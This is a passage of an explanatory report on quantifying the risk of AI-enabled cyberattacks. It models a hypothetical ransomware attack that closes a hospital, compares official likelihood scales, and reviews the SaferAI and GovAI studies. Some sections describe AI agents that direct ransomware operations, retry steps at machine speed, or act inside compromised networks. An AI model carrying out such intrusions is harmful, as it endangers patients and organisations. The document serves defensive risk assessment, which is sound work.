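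When estimating likelihood, it is better to measure a step by its probability of success than by its cost. Cost mainly affects how many groups attack and how often. In the hospital case, cheaper attacks should raise the number of attempts above 40 a year, and better attacks should raise the chance of getting through a step.

Capacity can also limit attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* looks for "rate-limiting" steps, such as finding new victims, which become much harder as attackers do more of them. The institute expects AI to increase attacks significantly if it helps with every rate-limiting step, doesn't help defenders as much, and attacks don't grow enough to provoke a crackdown.

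The requirement to help with every such step makes sense when estimating the number of attacks, since a shortage of negotiators can still limit how many a gang carries out. It doesn't apply to the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because doubling the probability of success at any one step doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, if the other probabilities stay the same.

Scoring an attack by its easiest step can also hide a harder one. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) scores how much effort an attacker would need to use AI at each of four stages, from 0 if a ready-made tool exists to 3 if the attacker can't even generate training data automatically. The overall score is the lowest of the four, on the reasoning that one easily automated stage already leaves the victim more exposed. That can help a security team decide which flaw to fix first, but it doesn't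 show whether AI can carry out the whole attack. If AI could write perfect phishing emails and do nothing else, the hospital attack would still score 0. To find the bottleneck, the analyst needs the highest score.

### What the lists leave out

The version of ATT&CK that Guru and colleagues used, number 18, had no entry for an AI system that directs a whole operation.

ATT&CK has entries on AI, but they describe it as an aid to particular tasks. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* covers attackers who use a chatbot to research a target, and another entry covers obtaining AI tools to draft messages or write basic scripts. The October 2026 version added more techniques that involve AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. An analyst should check the current version before assuming that the gap Guru and colleagues reported in June still exists.

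Listing more techniques may not show who or what directed an attack, because direction concerns how the steps connect. El Economista's *Ciberdelincuentes usan IA para atacar con ransomware a una organización mexicana* (2026) reports that a criminal working with the ransomware group The Gentlemen connected an AI assistant to carry out actions inside compromised systems. The campaign reached more than two dozen organisations in six countries. A list of the techniques would look much the same whether the criminal or the assistant had chosen each action.

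Guru and colleagues, who are discussing changes with MITRE, suggest new categories that cut across the existing ones. In a likelihood estimate, the analyst should include "AI directs the operation" in the assumed state and consider how it changes the speed and chance of success of every step. It should not be added as a fifth step, since gangs can close hospitals without it.

The lists also cover little of what happens outside the network. Golden Gate Institute points out that Google DeepMind's framework doesn't discuss skills such as money laundering, which criminals need to profit from an attack. The hospital's paper procedures are missing too, because a catalogue of attackers' techniques doesn't cover how a victim copes.

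### Representing steps in 2030

AI has already changed the speed of attacks more than the order of their steps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using AI agent frameworks. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) reports that American, Swiss, Italian and German alerts all describe familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. By 2030, modeling an attack as a chain in which the attacker takes one step at a time and tries each step once could be badly wrong, even if all four steps are still necessary.

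Some steps may merge. If an agent goes from a stolen login to locked systems within an hour, defenders have little chance to catch it in between, and experts have little basis for judging the spread and the deployment separately. The analyst can replace these two steps with one, in which an agent with access locks the admissions systems before anyone intervenes. To compare the new step's probability with 2026, the analyst multiplies the 2026 probabilities of the two original steps.

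Agents may also try several routes at once. This calls for an "or" branch in place of a single step. If three routes each have a 20% chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

They probably aren't independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and an alarm on one route may lead the hospital to close the others. The true figure could be much nearer 20%, so the analyst should calculate both.

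Cheap repetition could matter most. In a simple chain, a failed step ends the attack, but an agent that costs almost nothing to run can try again until the defenders lock it out. If each try has a chance s of success and a chance d of a permanent lockout, and otherwise the agent can repeat it indefinitely, its eventual chance of success is

s / (s + d).

With s and d both at 5%, a gang limited to one try has a 5% chance of success, a gang limited to ten has about 33%, and a gang with unlimited tries has 50%. More tries raise the chance of success even if the AI gets no better at the task. Noticing failed tries lowers it. If the hospital raises the chance of a lockout to 20% per try, even a gang with unlimited tries succeeds only 20% of the time.

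These repeated tries count as part of the step. Each of the 40 attempts a year in the hospital case is a sustained effort against a company, so an agent that tries 500 passwords at one company in a night is still making one attempt.

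## Choosing likelihood bands and saying what they mean

Suppose the estimates for the four steps, combined with 40 attempts a year, give a 26% chance of a hospital closure in 2026. An analyst who reports this to a health ministry will probably have to place it on an official scale. A 26% chance is "unlikely" on some scales and falls in the highest category on others.

### Four published scales

British and American intelligence analysts each have a set of seven terms for likelihood. The British set is called the PHIA yardstick, after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Its current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American set is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), better known as ICD 203.

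| UK yardstick | Range | US directive (either term) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
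| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The gaps between the British ranges add up to about 30 percentage points. The scale has no term for 22%, 37% or exactly 50%, for example. Adjacent American ranges share an endpoint, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Neither scale specifies a time period, so the analyst has to state one with each estimate.

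The UK government uses a different scale for national emergencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives each risk a score from 1 to 5 and matches the scores to the yardstick's terms:

| Level | Chance of happening at least once in the period | Yardstick terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | "Unlikely" and every term above it |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
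| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Remote chance |

The period is two years for malicious risks, including cyberattacks, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps these levels and periods, and explains that malicious threats get the shorter period because they can change much faster.

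The register's terms match the yardstick only loosely. "Highly unlikely" covers about 10–20% in the intelligence guidance but 5–25% in the register. The 2026 guide also describes a pandemic's 5–25% likelihood as "High", so official documents have used both "high" and "highly unlikely" for the same range.

The last scale was designed for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use likelihood levels that each cover a factor of ten, except at the very bottom:

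| Level | Odds |
|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 up to certainty |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| LL-0 | Impossible, or up to 1 in 1 trillion |

The assessor chooses the period, such as one year or five. The bands leave a gap between LL-1 and LL-0, but few analysts will need to distinguish a chance of 1 in a billion from zero.

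Wisakanto and colleagues give everyday examples for each level to help assessors judge the odds, but several are under the wrong level. They list rolling a double six three times in a row under LL-6, but the chance is 1 in 46,656, which is LL-4. Two poker hands, the straight flush and four of a kind, are swapped. Anyone who borrows the scale should keep the odds and recalculate the examples.

### Where a 26% chance falls

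Here is the hospital estimate on each scale, with a slightly lower chance and a much higher one for comparison:

| Scale | 24% | 26% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK yardstick | No term | Unlikely | Highly likely |
| US directive | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very likely |
| National Risk Register | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) | Level 5 (highest) |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | LL-8 (highest) | LL-8 (highest) | LL-8 (highest) |

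So 26% is "unlikely" to both countries' intelligence analysts and in the top level of the other two scales. The scales differ because people built them for different jobs. Intelligence analysts judge many kinds of questions, including whether something has already happened, so they need terms for the whole range from 0 to 100%. The risk register compares emergencies such as pandemics and national power cuts. The UK government explains that the register's top level starts as low as 25% because all the risks it assesses are relatively unlikely. Level 5 therefore means "likely for a national emergency", and an event at that level may still have a less than 50% chance of happening.

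Wisakanto and colleagues also wanted to cover harms up to a global catastrophe. Seven of their nine levels are for chances of 1% or less, all of which the yardstick calls a "remote chance". If an attack could kill millions of people, the difference between a chance of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 matters a great deal. But their scale doesn't help track the hospital scenario. If better AI agents raised the chance of a closure from 26% in 2026 to 90% in 2030, the level would be the same in both years.

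The periods need matching too. The hospital estimate covers one calendar year, while the register would give a cyberattack two. If the chance is 26% in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one closure in two years is

1 − 0.74² ≈ 45%.

That is still level 5, but on the yardstick it is a "realistic possibility" instead of "unlikely". For a smaller risk, the level could change too. An analyst who forgot to convert a 14% chance per year would rate it level 4, but over two years it comes to 26%, which is level 5.

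### Stating confidence separately from likelihood

A likelihood of 26% could come from hundreds of similar cases or from one expert's guess. Analytic confidence describes how well supported the estimate is, and it is separate from the likelihood itself. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%, while an analyst might estimate a 2% chance of an unprecedented attack but have very little confidence in that figure.

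The UK government has its analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They consider how good the information is, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also write a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

Such explanations haven't always been standard. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the war, used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required agencies to check how well their reports expressed uncertainty. Under the 2007 version of ICD 203, analysts had to state their level of confidence and its basis.

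The current directive also forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers can confuse the two. For example, some will take "We have high confidence that a closure is unlikely" to mean that a closure is very unlikely, when the analyst only meant that the evidence for "unlikely" is good. "We have low confidence that a closure will happen" is worse, because it could mean either that the evidence is weak or that a closure is unlikely.

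The hospital estimate therefore needs at least two sentences:

> There is a 26% chance (unlikely) that, during 2026, an extortion attack will stop at least one hospital in the country from taking any emergency patients for 24 hours in a row. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have few records of attacks in which criminals used AI agents, and the agents are improving quickly. Six months of reports to the health ministry's incident register would show whether our figure for the number of attempts is roughly right.

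Only the first sentence can be checked against events. If no hospital closes, that doesn't show that confidence should have been higher.

The analyst can supplement the rating with a range, for example by writing that the chance is 26% but that better data could plausibly move the estimate anywhere between 10% and 45%. In the UK government's risk register, lines extending from a plotted risk similarly show the uncertainty in its score. A range is more informative than "low confidence" alone, since two analysts may mean different things by "low". It still needs the explanation, because it doesn't show whether the doubt is about the number of attacks or the hospital's backups.

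### How readers understand probability words

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% may look more precise than the evidence allows. But the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people vary substantially in how they interpret such words. One reader might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Their interpretation also depends on context, including how common they already think the event is.

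Publishing a table of definitions doesn't solve this, because few readers look at it. Budescu and colleagues gave people eight sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), such as a statement that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and asked what probability the authors meant. One group could click on a link to the official definitions, while the other saw the numbers in brackets after each term. Average agreement with the definitions was 27% with the link and 40% with the brackets. People opened the link only about one time in eight.

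The IPCC's definitions overlap, which may have contributed to the low scores. "Likely" means anything above 66%, including the range for "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) with the US directive's ranges, which don't overlap. They randomly assigned 924 members of the public to four groups. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One group saw only the words. Another could open a table of definitions, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets beside the term.

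Each participant gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the authors meant. Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how much the participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a participant thought it meant 1–15%, the two ranges overlapped by 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, for a score of 53%.

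The average score was 32% without definitions and 66% with the range in brackets. The other two formats made little difference. Readers did worst on "unlikely", the term that applies to the hospital closure. By the same scoring, someone who knew the British yardstick and assumed the American "unlikely" also meant 25–35% would score only 40%.

These participants had volunteered for a larger research project and mostly lived in Australia, so officials who read such reports weekly might do better. But even with the official range printed next to the word, the average overlap was only two-thirds.

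When a likelihood is given as both a word and a number, it is probably better to put the number first, as in "26% (unlikely)" rather than "unlikely (26%)". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, who compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to think of outcomes at the extreme end of what was possible, or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. People seem to give more weight to whatever they read first.

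Writers can be inconsistent too. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts used a wide variety of phrases for uncertainty, left out some of the official ones and gave others different meanings. Using a number avoids this problem but doesn't improve the judgement behind it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

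Replacing both a 26% and a 30% chance with "unlikely" can discard a difference that forecasters may be able to judge. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into bands like those that intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss wasn't confined to extreme probabilities or to events in the near future.

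The size of the loss depends on the band. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the cost of a wrong forecast. With q at 26%, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.192. Now suppose that a reader knows only the band and assumes the chance is in the middle of it:

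| Band | Middle of the band | Added to the expected score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK "unlikely" | 30% | 0.002 | 1% |
| US "unlikely" | 32.5% | 0.004 | 2% |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' LL-8 | 55% | 0.084 | 44% |
| National Risk Register level 5 | 62.5% | 0.133 | 69% |

For this estimate, the two intelligence scales lose very little accuracy, while the other two lose a lot because their top levels are wide. A reader can reduce the loss for LL-8 by using the geometric mean of its limits, about 32%, which suits a scale built on factors of ten.

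The tournament does not show that analysts should always give exact figures. Its questions were settled soon enough to score, and nobody has comparable evidence for attacks by AI systems in 2030. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors about rare events. Forecasting 1 in 1,000 when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 overestimates the risk tenfold but adds less than 0.000001 to the expected score.

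### Why a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Organisations often plot likelihood against severity on a grid and use each cell's rating to decide which risks to deal with first. Cox, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), proved that such a grid can rank a risk with lower expected loss (probability times severity) above one with higher expected loss, even when everyone scores both correctly.

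Every risk in a cell of a risk matrix gets the same rating, although expected loss varies across the cell. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) gives 41 to 200 deaths as an indicator of impact level 3. Judged by deaths alone, a 26% chance of 50 deaths and a 24% chance of 190 deaths both have impact level 3, but the first has likelihood level 5 and the second has level 4. The first risk therefore looks worse on the matrix, even though its expected loss is 13 deaths, compared with about 46 for the second. A similar pair exists wherever two cells with different ratings share an edge, so moving the boundary changes which risks are affected but doesn't remove the problem.

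The errors are worst when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, as is common with attacks. Cox's argument can be shown with a grid of four cells, with probability and severity both on a scale from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. Risks that are low on both get a "low" rating, and risks that are high on one get "medium". Suppose that the severity of each risk is 0.75 minus its probability:

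| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| B | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Risk A has more than twice the expected loss of the others but a lower rating. Every "low" risk along the line has a greater expected loss than every "medium" one, so using the ratings to choose between them would be worse than choosing at random.

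Some risk matrices give rare catastrophes less weight than their expected loss implies. In the matrix that Wisakanto and colleagues use, a 2% chance of two deaths gets a risk level of 4, while a 0.009% chance of 30,000 deaths gets 3, even though the second has nearly 70 times the expected deaths. One defence of matrices is that expected loss is the wrong standard. Kaplan and Garrick also rejected it, and a government may reasonably give a rare catastrophe more weight than its expected loss implies. But that doesn't justify these rankings, because a cautious planner would also worry more about the second risk.

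Another defence is that a matrix is only meant for a first sort. The 2026 UK register has 95 risks, and a planner needs to see them together. The register's likelihood levels rise by factors of five, as do its thresholds for deaths, so expected deaths within a typical cell vary by a factor of about 25. For example, a risk at likelihood level 4 and impact level 3 could have from 2 to 50 expected deaths. The matrix is precise enough to separate a pandemic from a rail accident, but not to choose between two similar attacks on hospitals.

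An analyst can express uncertainty by giving a range, while putting the estimate in a matrix cell adds a rounding error to whatever error was already there. This weakens another defence of matrices, that the inputs are too uncertain for exact calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues make this case for bands in general, arguing that a single figure for an unprecedented event would give a false impression of precision. They also require assessors to document the reasoning behind every score, which is a better safeguard because a reader who doubts a rating can look up what it was based on.

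Averaging likelihood scores can also give the wrong level. The UK government gives conventional attacks on infrastructure a single score, averaged across several scenarios. If one scenario had a 60% chance and another 2%, their levels would be 5 and 3, which average 4, or "5–25%". But the average of the two chances is 31%, which is level 5. An analyst who needs an average should average the chances before converting to a level.

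### Choosing between a band and a number

Wide bands suit rare events for which the analyst can judge only the order of magnitude. An attack that closes every hospital in the country for a week might have a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and nobody could defend a figure as precise as 1 in 3,700. LL-5 expresses that judgement accurately, whereas "remote chance" could mean anything up to 5%.

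A number is better than a band for any estimate used in a further calculation. If all four steps of an attack were "unlikely" on the British yardstick, the chance of completing them all could be from 0.4% to 1.5%. If all four were LL-8, it could be from 0.01% to 100%. The analyst should therefore estimate each step as a number and convert only the final result to a band. A number is also better for uplift, because a baseline of 26% and an estimate of 34% with AI are both "unlikely", and a reader who saw only the words would conclude that AI made no difference.

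For the hospital closure, the analyst would do best to give the number first, then the term and its range: "26% (unlikely, 25–35%)". The analyst should also name the scale, because the American range for "unlikely" is more than twice as wide. If the plausible range is 10% to 45%, the analyst should give it along with the best estimate, because it covers three of the yardstick's terms.

An estimate that falls in a gap between two bands should be reported unchanged. The UK's yardstick guidance has no rule for such cases, but writing "23%, between 'highly unlikely' and 'unlikely'" is more honest than rounding to 25% to fit a term. If the ministry's form allows only one term, the analyst can pick the nearest, here "unlikely", and still print the number. Deciding on that rule before making the estimate removes the temptation to choose whichever term sounds better.

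The number is also useful when an estimate changes. If the analyst raises the chance of a closure from 24% to 26%, the risk register's level goes from 4 to 5, and readers who see only the levels may think the danger has grown sharply.

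## Estimating each step and combining the steps

The 26% chance of a hospital closure in 2026 has so far been an assumption. To calculate it, an analyst needs the number of attempts in the year and the probability of passing each of the four steps, but can look up almost none of these numbers.

### Where the numbers come from

Records of past attacks are the best source where they exist, but they seldom cover a whole attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that criminals mostly reveal their successes and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A register may therefore show how many hospitals had their files locked but not how many gangs tried. Old figures can also mislead because attackers change their methods. The ransomware group Clop used to lock its victims' files as well as steal copies, but it now increasingly only steals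 copies, which wouldn't force an emergency department to close.

A record with no attacks can lead analysts to set too low an upper bound on the chance of one. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) assume that North Korea could have launched a major worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) between 1998 and 2009. It launched none in those 12 years, and they infer an upper bound of 8% a year. But if the chance of an attack were 8% each year, the chance of 12 years without one would still be more than a third. The yearly chance would have to be about 22% for the chance of such a record to fall to 1 in 20.

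Tests of AI systems are useful for estimating steps that AI has changed too recently for the change to appear in the records. Suppose an agent spreads through a practice network in 60% of runs. Nobody is monitoring the practice network, so the rate against a real hospital is probably lower, and someone has to judge by how much. An experiment comparing attackers with and without AI would give the most direct evidence. But such experiments are expensive, nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers, and they only cover existing AI. SaferAI's team instead asked for the probability of each step if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. This method also works for future models, but someone still has to judge how solving the task relates to carrying out the attack.

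Experts supply whatever is left. For the hospital, the invented estimates look like this:

| Step | Probability, given that the gang has passed the earlier steps | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.10 | Records of phishing against similar companies |
| Spread inside the network | 0.30 | Tests on practice networks, which security specialists adjust for monitoring |
| Deployment without being stopped | 0.25 | Security specialists |
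| Disruption lasting 24 hours | 0.20 | People who run emergency departments |

### Asking experts with the IDEA procedure

Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert answers alone, discusses the answers with the group, then answers alone again, and the analyst combines the final answers.

Suppose the analyst asks six people who run emergency departments about the last step. One gives a lowest plausible value of 10%, a highest of 35% and a best guess of 20%, and is 70% confident that the true value is between 10% and 35%. Giving the extremes first makes the expert consider how the day might go unusually well or badly before making a best guess. Experts choose their own confidence level because people asked for a "90% range" tend to make it too narrow.

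The analyst can't directly compare a range that one expert is 70% confident in with a range that another is 90% confident in. A simple fix is to stretch each range in proportion to the confidence level, so a 70% range of 10–35% becomes a 90% range of about 7–39%. SaferAI instead fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers.

The experts discuss their estimates to find misunderstandings. An expert whose best guess is 60% may have been imagining a hospital with no paper procedure, while the others' hospitals rehearse theirs twice a year. That expert might then revise the estimate, or might convince the others that the rehearsals are unrealistic. Answering alone afterwards makes it easier to disagree with the most senior person in the room.

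How the analyst combines the answers can matter as much as the discussion. If the final best guesses are 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25% and 60%, the mean is 25% but the median is 20%. The mean gives the outlier more influence, which is appropriate if that expert knows something the others don't, but not if they misread the question. The experts' written reasons help the analyst judge which is the case. The table uses the median.

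### The calculation for one year

The hospital profile counted only sustained efforts, four from each of ten groups, for a total of 40. Records of attacks usually also include groups that try briefly and move on. Suppose this wider count gives 20 groups making 10 attempts each, or 200 attempts a year, and 20 of those attempts get into a network, so the probability of initial access is 0.10. If all 20 break-ins came from the 40 sustained efforts, the probability on the narrow count is 0.50. Both counts give 20 break-ins a year, but an analyst who combined the 200 attempts with the 0.50 probability would predict five times too many closures.

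The chance that one of the 200 attempts passes all four steps is

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

The expected number of closures in the year is therefore 200 × 0.0015 = 0.30. That isn't the probability of a closure, because some years would have two or more. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of no closures is e^(−0.30), about 74%, and the chance of at least one is

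1 − e^(−0.30) ≈ 26%.

This result is very sensitive to the estimates for the steps. If every step were 50% more likely (0.15, 0.45, 0.375 and 0.30), the expected number of closures would be 1.52 and the chance of at least one would be about 78%. If every step were a third less likely, that chance would be about 6%. Few experts could confidently say whether a gang's chance of spreading through a network is 20%, 30% or 45%, yet errors of that size in all four steps are enough to change a closure from unlikely to likely.

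The baseline without AI agents is calculated the same way. The profile assumed 24 sustained attempts in that case instead of 40, and reducing the wider count in the same proportion gives 120. If the chance of initial access is 0.08, the chance of spreading is 0.20, and the last two steps stay the same, the expected number of closures is 120 × 0.08 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.096, and the chance of at least one is about 9%. The uplift from AI is therefore about 17 percentage points. AI slightly more than triples the expected number of closures, although each factor in the calculation less than doubles.

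### Other routes

The 26% chance covers only closures that begin with a phished login. If other routes account for one closure in five, as in the invented record of past cases, the expected number of closures rises from 0.30 to 0.375 and the chance of at least one rises to about 31%. If other routes account for two in five, the expected number is 0.50 and the chance is about 39%.

If the analyst models another route in detail, it matters whether a gang can try both. Suppose phishing gets a gang into a network 10% of the time and a website flaw 5% of the time. A gang that can try both has a chance of

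0.10 + 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 14.5%,

if the two are independent. A gang with time for only one has at most a 10% chance. SaferAI's models treat these as different kinds of branch, "or" and "choice", and using the wrong one would overstate the threat from a gang with few staff.

### When steps depend on each other

As in an event tree, experts have to estimate each probability on the assumption that the gang has already passed the earlier steps. They can easily forget this and give the average for all hospital companies instead.

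Suppose half the companies have weak security and half have strong security. Each step is 1.5 times as likely as the table's average at the weak companies, and half as likely at the strong ones. The chance of completing the attack is then about 0.76% at a weak company and 0.009% at a strong one. The average of these is 0.38%, more than twice the 0.15% from multiplying the averages in the table. The expected number of closures rises to 0.77, and the chance of at least one rises to about 54%.

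The reason is that a successful break-in is evidence that the company is weak. Gangs choose weak and strong companies equally often in this example, but 75% of the companies they get into are weak. The chance of spreading once a gang has got in is therefore 37.5% instead of 30%. An expert who answered the conditional question properly would give 37.5%, and multiplying the probabilities would then give the right result. The analyst should ask, "Of the companies that a gang has already got into, in how many would it reach the admissions systems?"

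A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities, and each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. In the hospital example, "quality of security" would point to all four steps. When the analyst enters the fact that a gang has got in, the software raises the chance that the company is weak from 50% to 75% and updates the probabilities of the later steps.

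In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. Their main reasons are that a network can combine different kinds of evidence, such as benchmark results and expert judgement, and that analysts can update it as new evidence arrives. They illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing.

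The drawback is that a network can need many probabilities. A step that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32, one for each combination, and an expert is unlikely to estimate that many carefully for every step. SaferAI's team kept its networks small by making each step depend only on the previous step and on an AI model's benchmark score. These networks can be used to calculate the chance of a complete attack, but they can't represent partial success, such as a gang that gets in but leaves traces that help defenders later.

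Attempts can also be linked to each other, which changes how closures are spread rather than their expected number. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this year's AI agents can't get past hospitals' monitoring, and a 50% chance that they are twice as effective as the estimates imply. The expected number of closures is still 0.30, but the chance of at least one falls from 26% to about 23%, because the closures bunch together in the bad case. The chance of two or more rises from about 4% to 6%. A health ministry deciding how many spare ambulances to keep might care more about this rise than about the lower chance of at least one closure.

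### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

Experts give a range for each step, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines these ranges. It draws a random value from each range, calculates the chance of a closure from those values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

For the hospital, suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each step's true probability lies between two-thirds and one and a half times the best guess. If the errors in the four steps are independent, the middle 90% of the simulated results runs from about 12% to 49%. This range is much narrower than the 6% to 78% from moving all four steps up or down together, because the computer rarely draws four high or four low values at once.

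The narrower range is right only if the errors are independent, but an expert who underestimates AI agents will probably do so at every step. SaferAI's team dealt with this by drawing all the values in each run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates are combined with each other.

Simulation also avoids a mistake in combining best guesses. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a curve whose mean is

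(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the most likely number of gangs is 20 but there could be as few as 10 or as many as 60, the mean is 25. Multiplying the most likely values would understate the expected harm, because it would use 20 instead of 25.

### SaferAI's estimates for nine attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports estimates from nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached. They estimated the uplift for one of the paper's nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company. The model for that scenario has ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so it required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the experts were not asked about any step with a baseline probability of at least 85%.

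For the other scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. The team gave each simulated expert the baseline figures and a benchmark task, and asked it to reason through the uplift. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team estimated the risk at two levels of AI capability. The lower level matched the best benchmark scores in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 12.5% on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The higher level was a hypothetical AI that could do all the tasks in both benchmarks. At the lower level, AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimated risk rose significantly further at the higher level, which is probably closer to what attackers can use now.

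AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The factor that contributed most to the uplift varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts argued that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure.

The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the risk were espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies. One explanation, found in the simulated experts' answers, is that the AI of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. The other is that the language model tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges, while the baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided. In the example of the gangs, the model might raise the most likely number from 20 to 21 but narrow the range from 10–60 to 18–24. The mean would then fall from 25 to 21, and the simulation would show a reduction in risk even though the most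 likely number had risen.

In the small-company scenario, where the team could compare them, the language model's probability estimates were mostly close to the human experts', differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The estimates differed much more for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, for which the language model's were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the experts' estimate of the total uplift was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model's estimates were also less consistent. They were sometimes lower for a harder task, although its instructions included the assumption that the AI could do the easier tasks as well.

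Agreement with humans doesn't show that either group was right. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate only a third as high, and another gave the same uplift for every task. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wide ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously, but others whose estimates were just as far away gave narrow ones.

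The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and the results support that advice. The "seven out of nine" result is largely one language model's judgement of scenarios that the team selected because it expected uplift. The team's models also leave out any improvement in defences. They are more useful for identifying which estimates matter. For example, better evidence on how many new attackers AI creates would settle more of the disagreement than another test of whether AI can write malware.

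### GovAI's study of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied one kind of attack in much more depth. They estimated how much damage would result if AI helped more people make worms that destroy or lock data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. By their estimate, WannaCry did roughly $1 billion of damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion, and they think worse versions could have done about $100 billion.

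They identify the bottleneck as an "elite exploit", which is code that takes control of a computer remotely, with at least administrator privileges and without the victim clicking on anything, and that works on more than 10 million machines. Hackers leaked such exploits from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, and both worms used them within about two months, which is good evidence that these exploits were the bottleneck. Prices also support this. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, and if ordinary hackers could make them, the supply would be large and the price would fall sharply.

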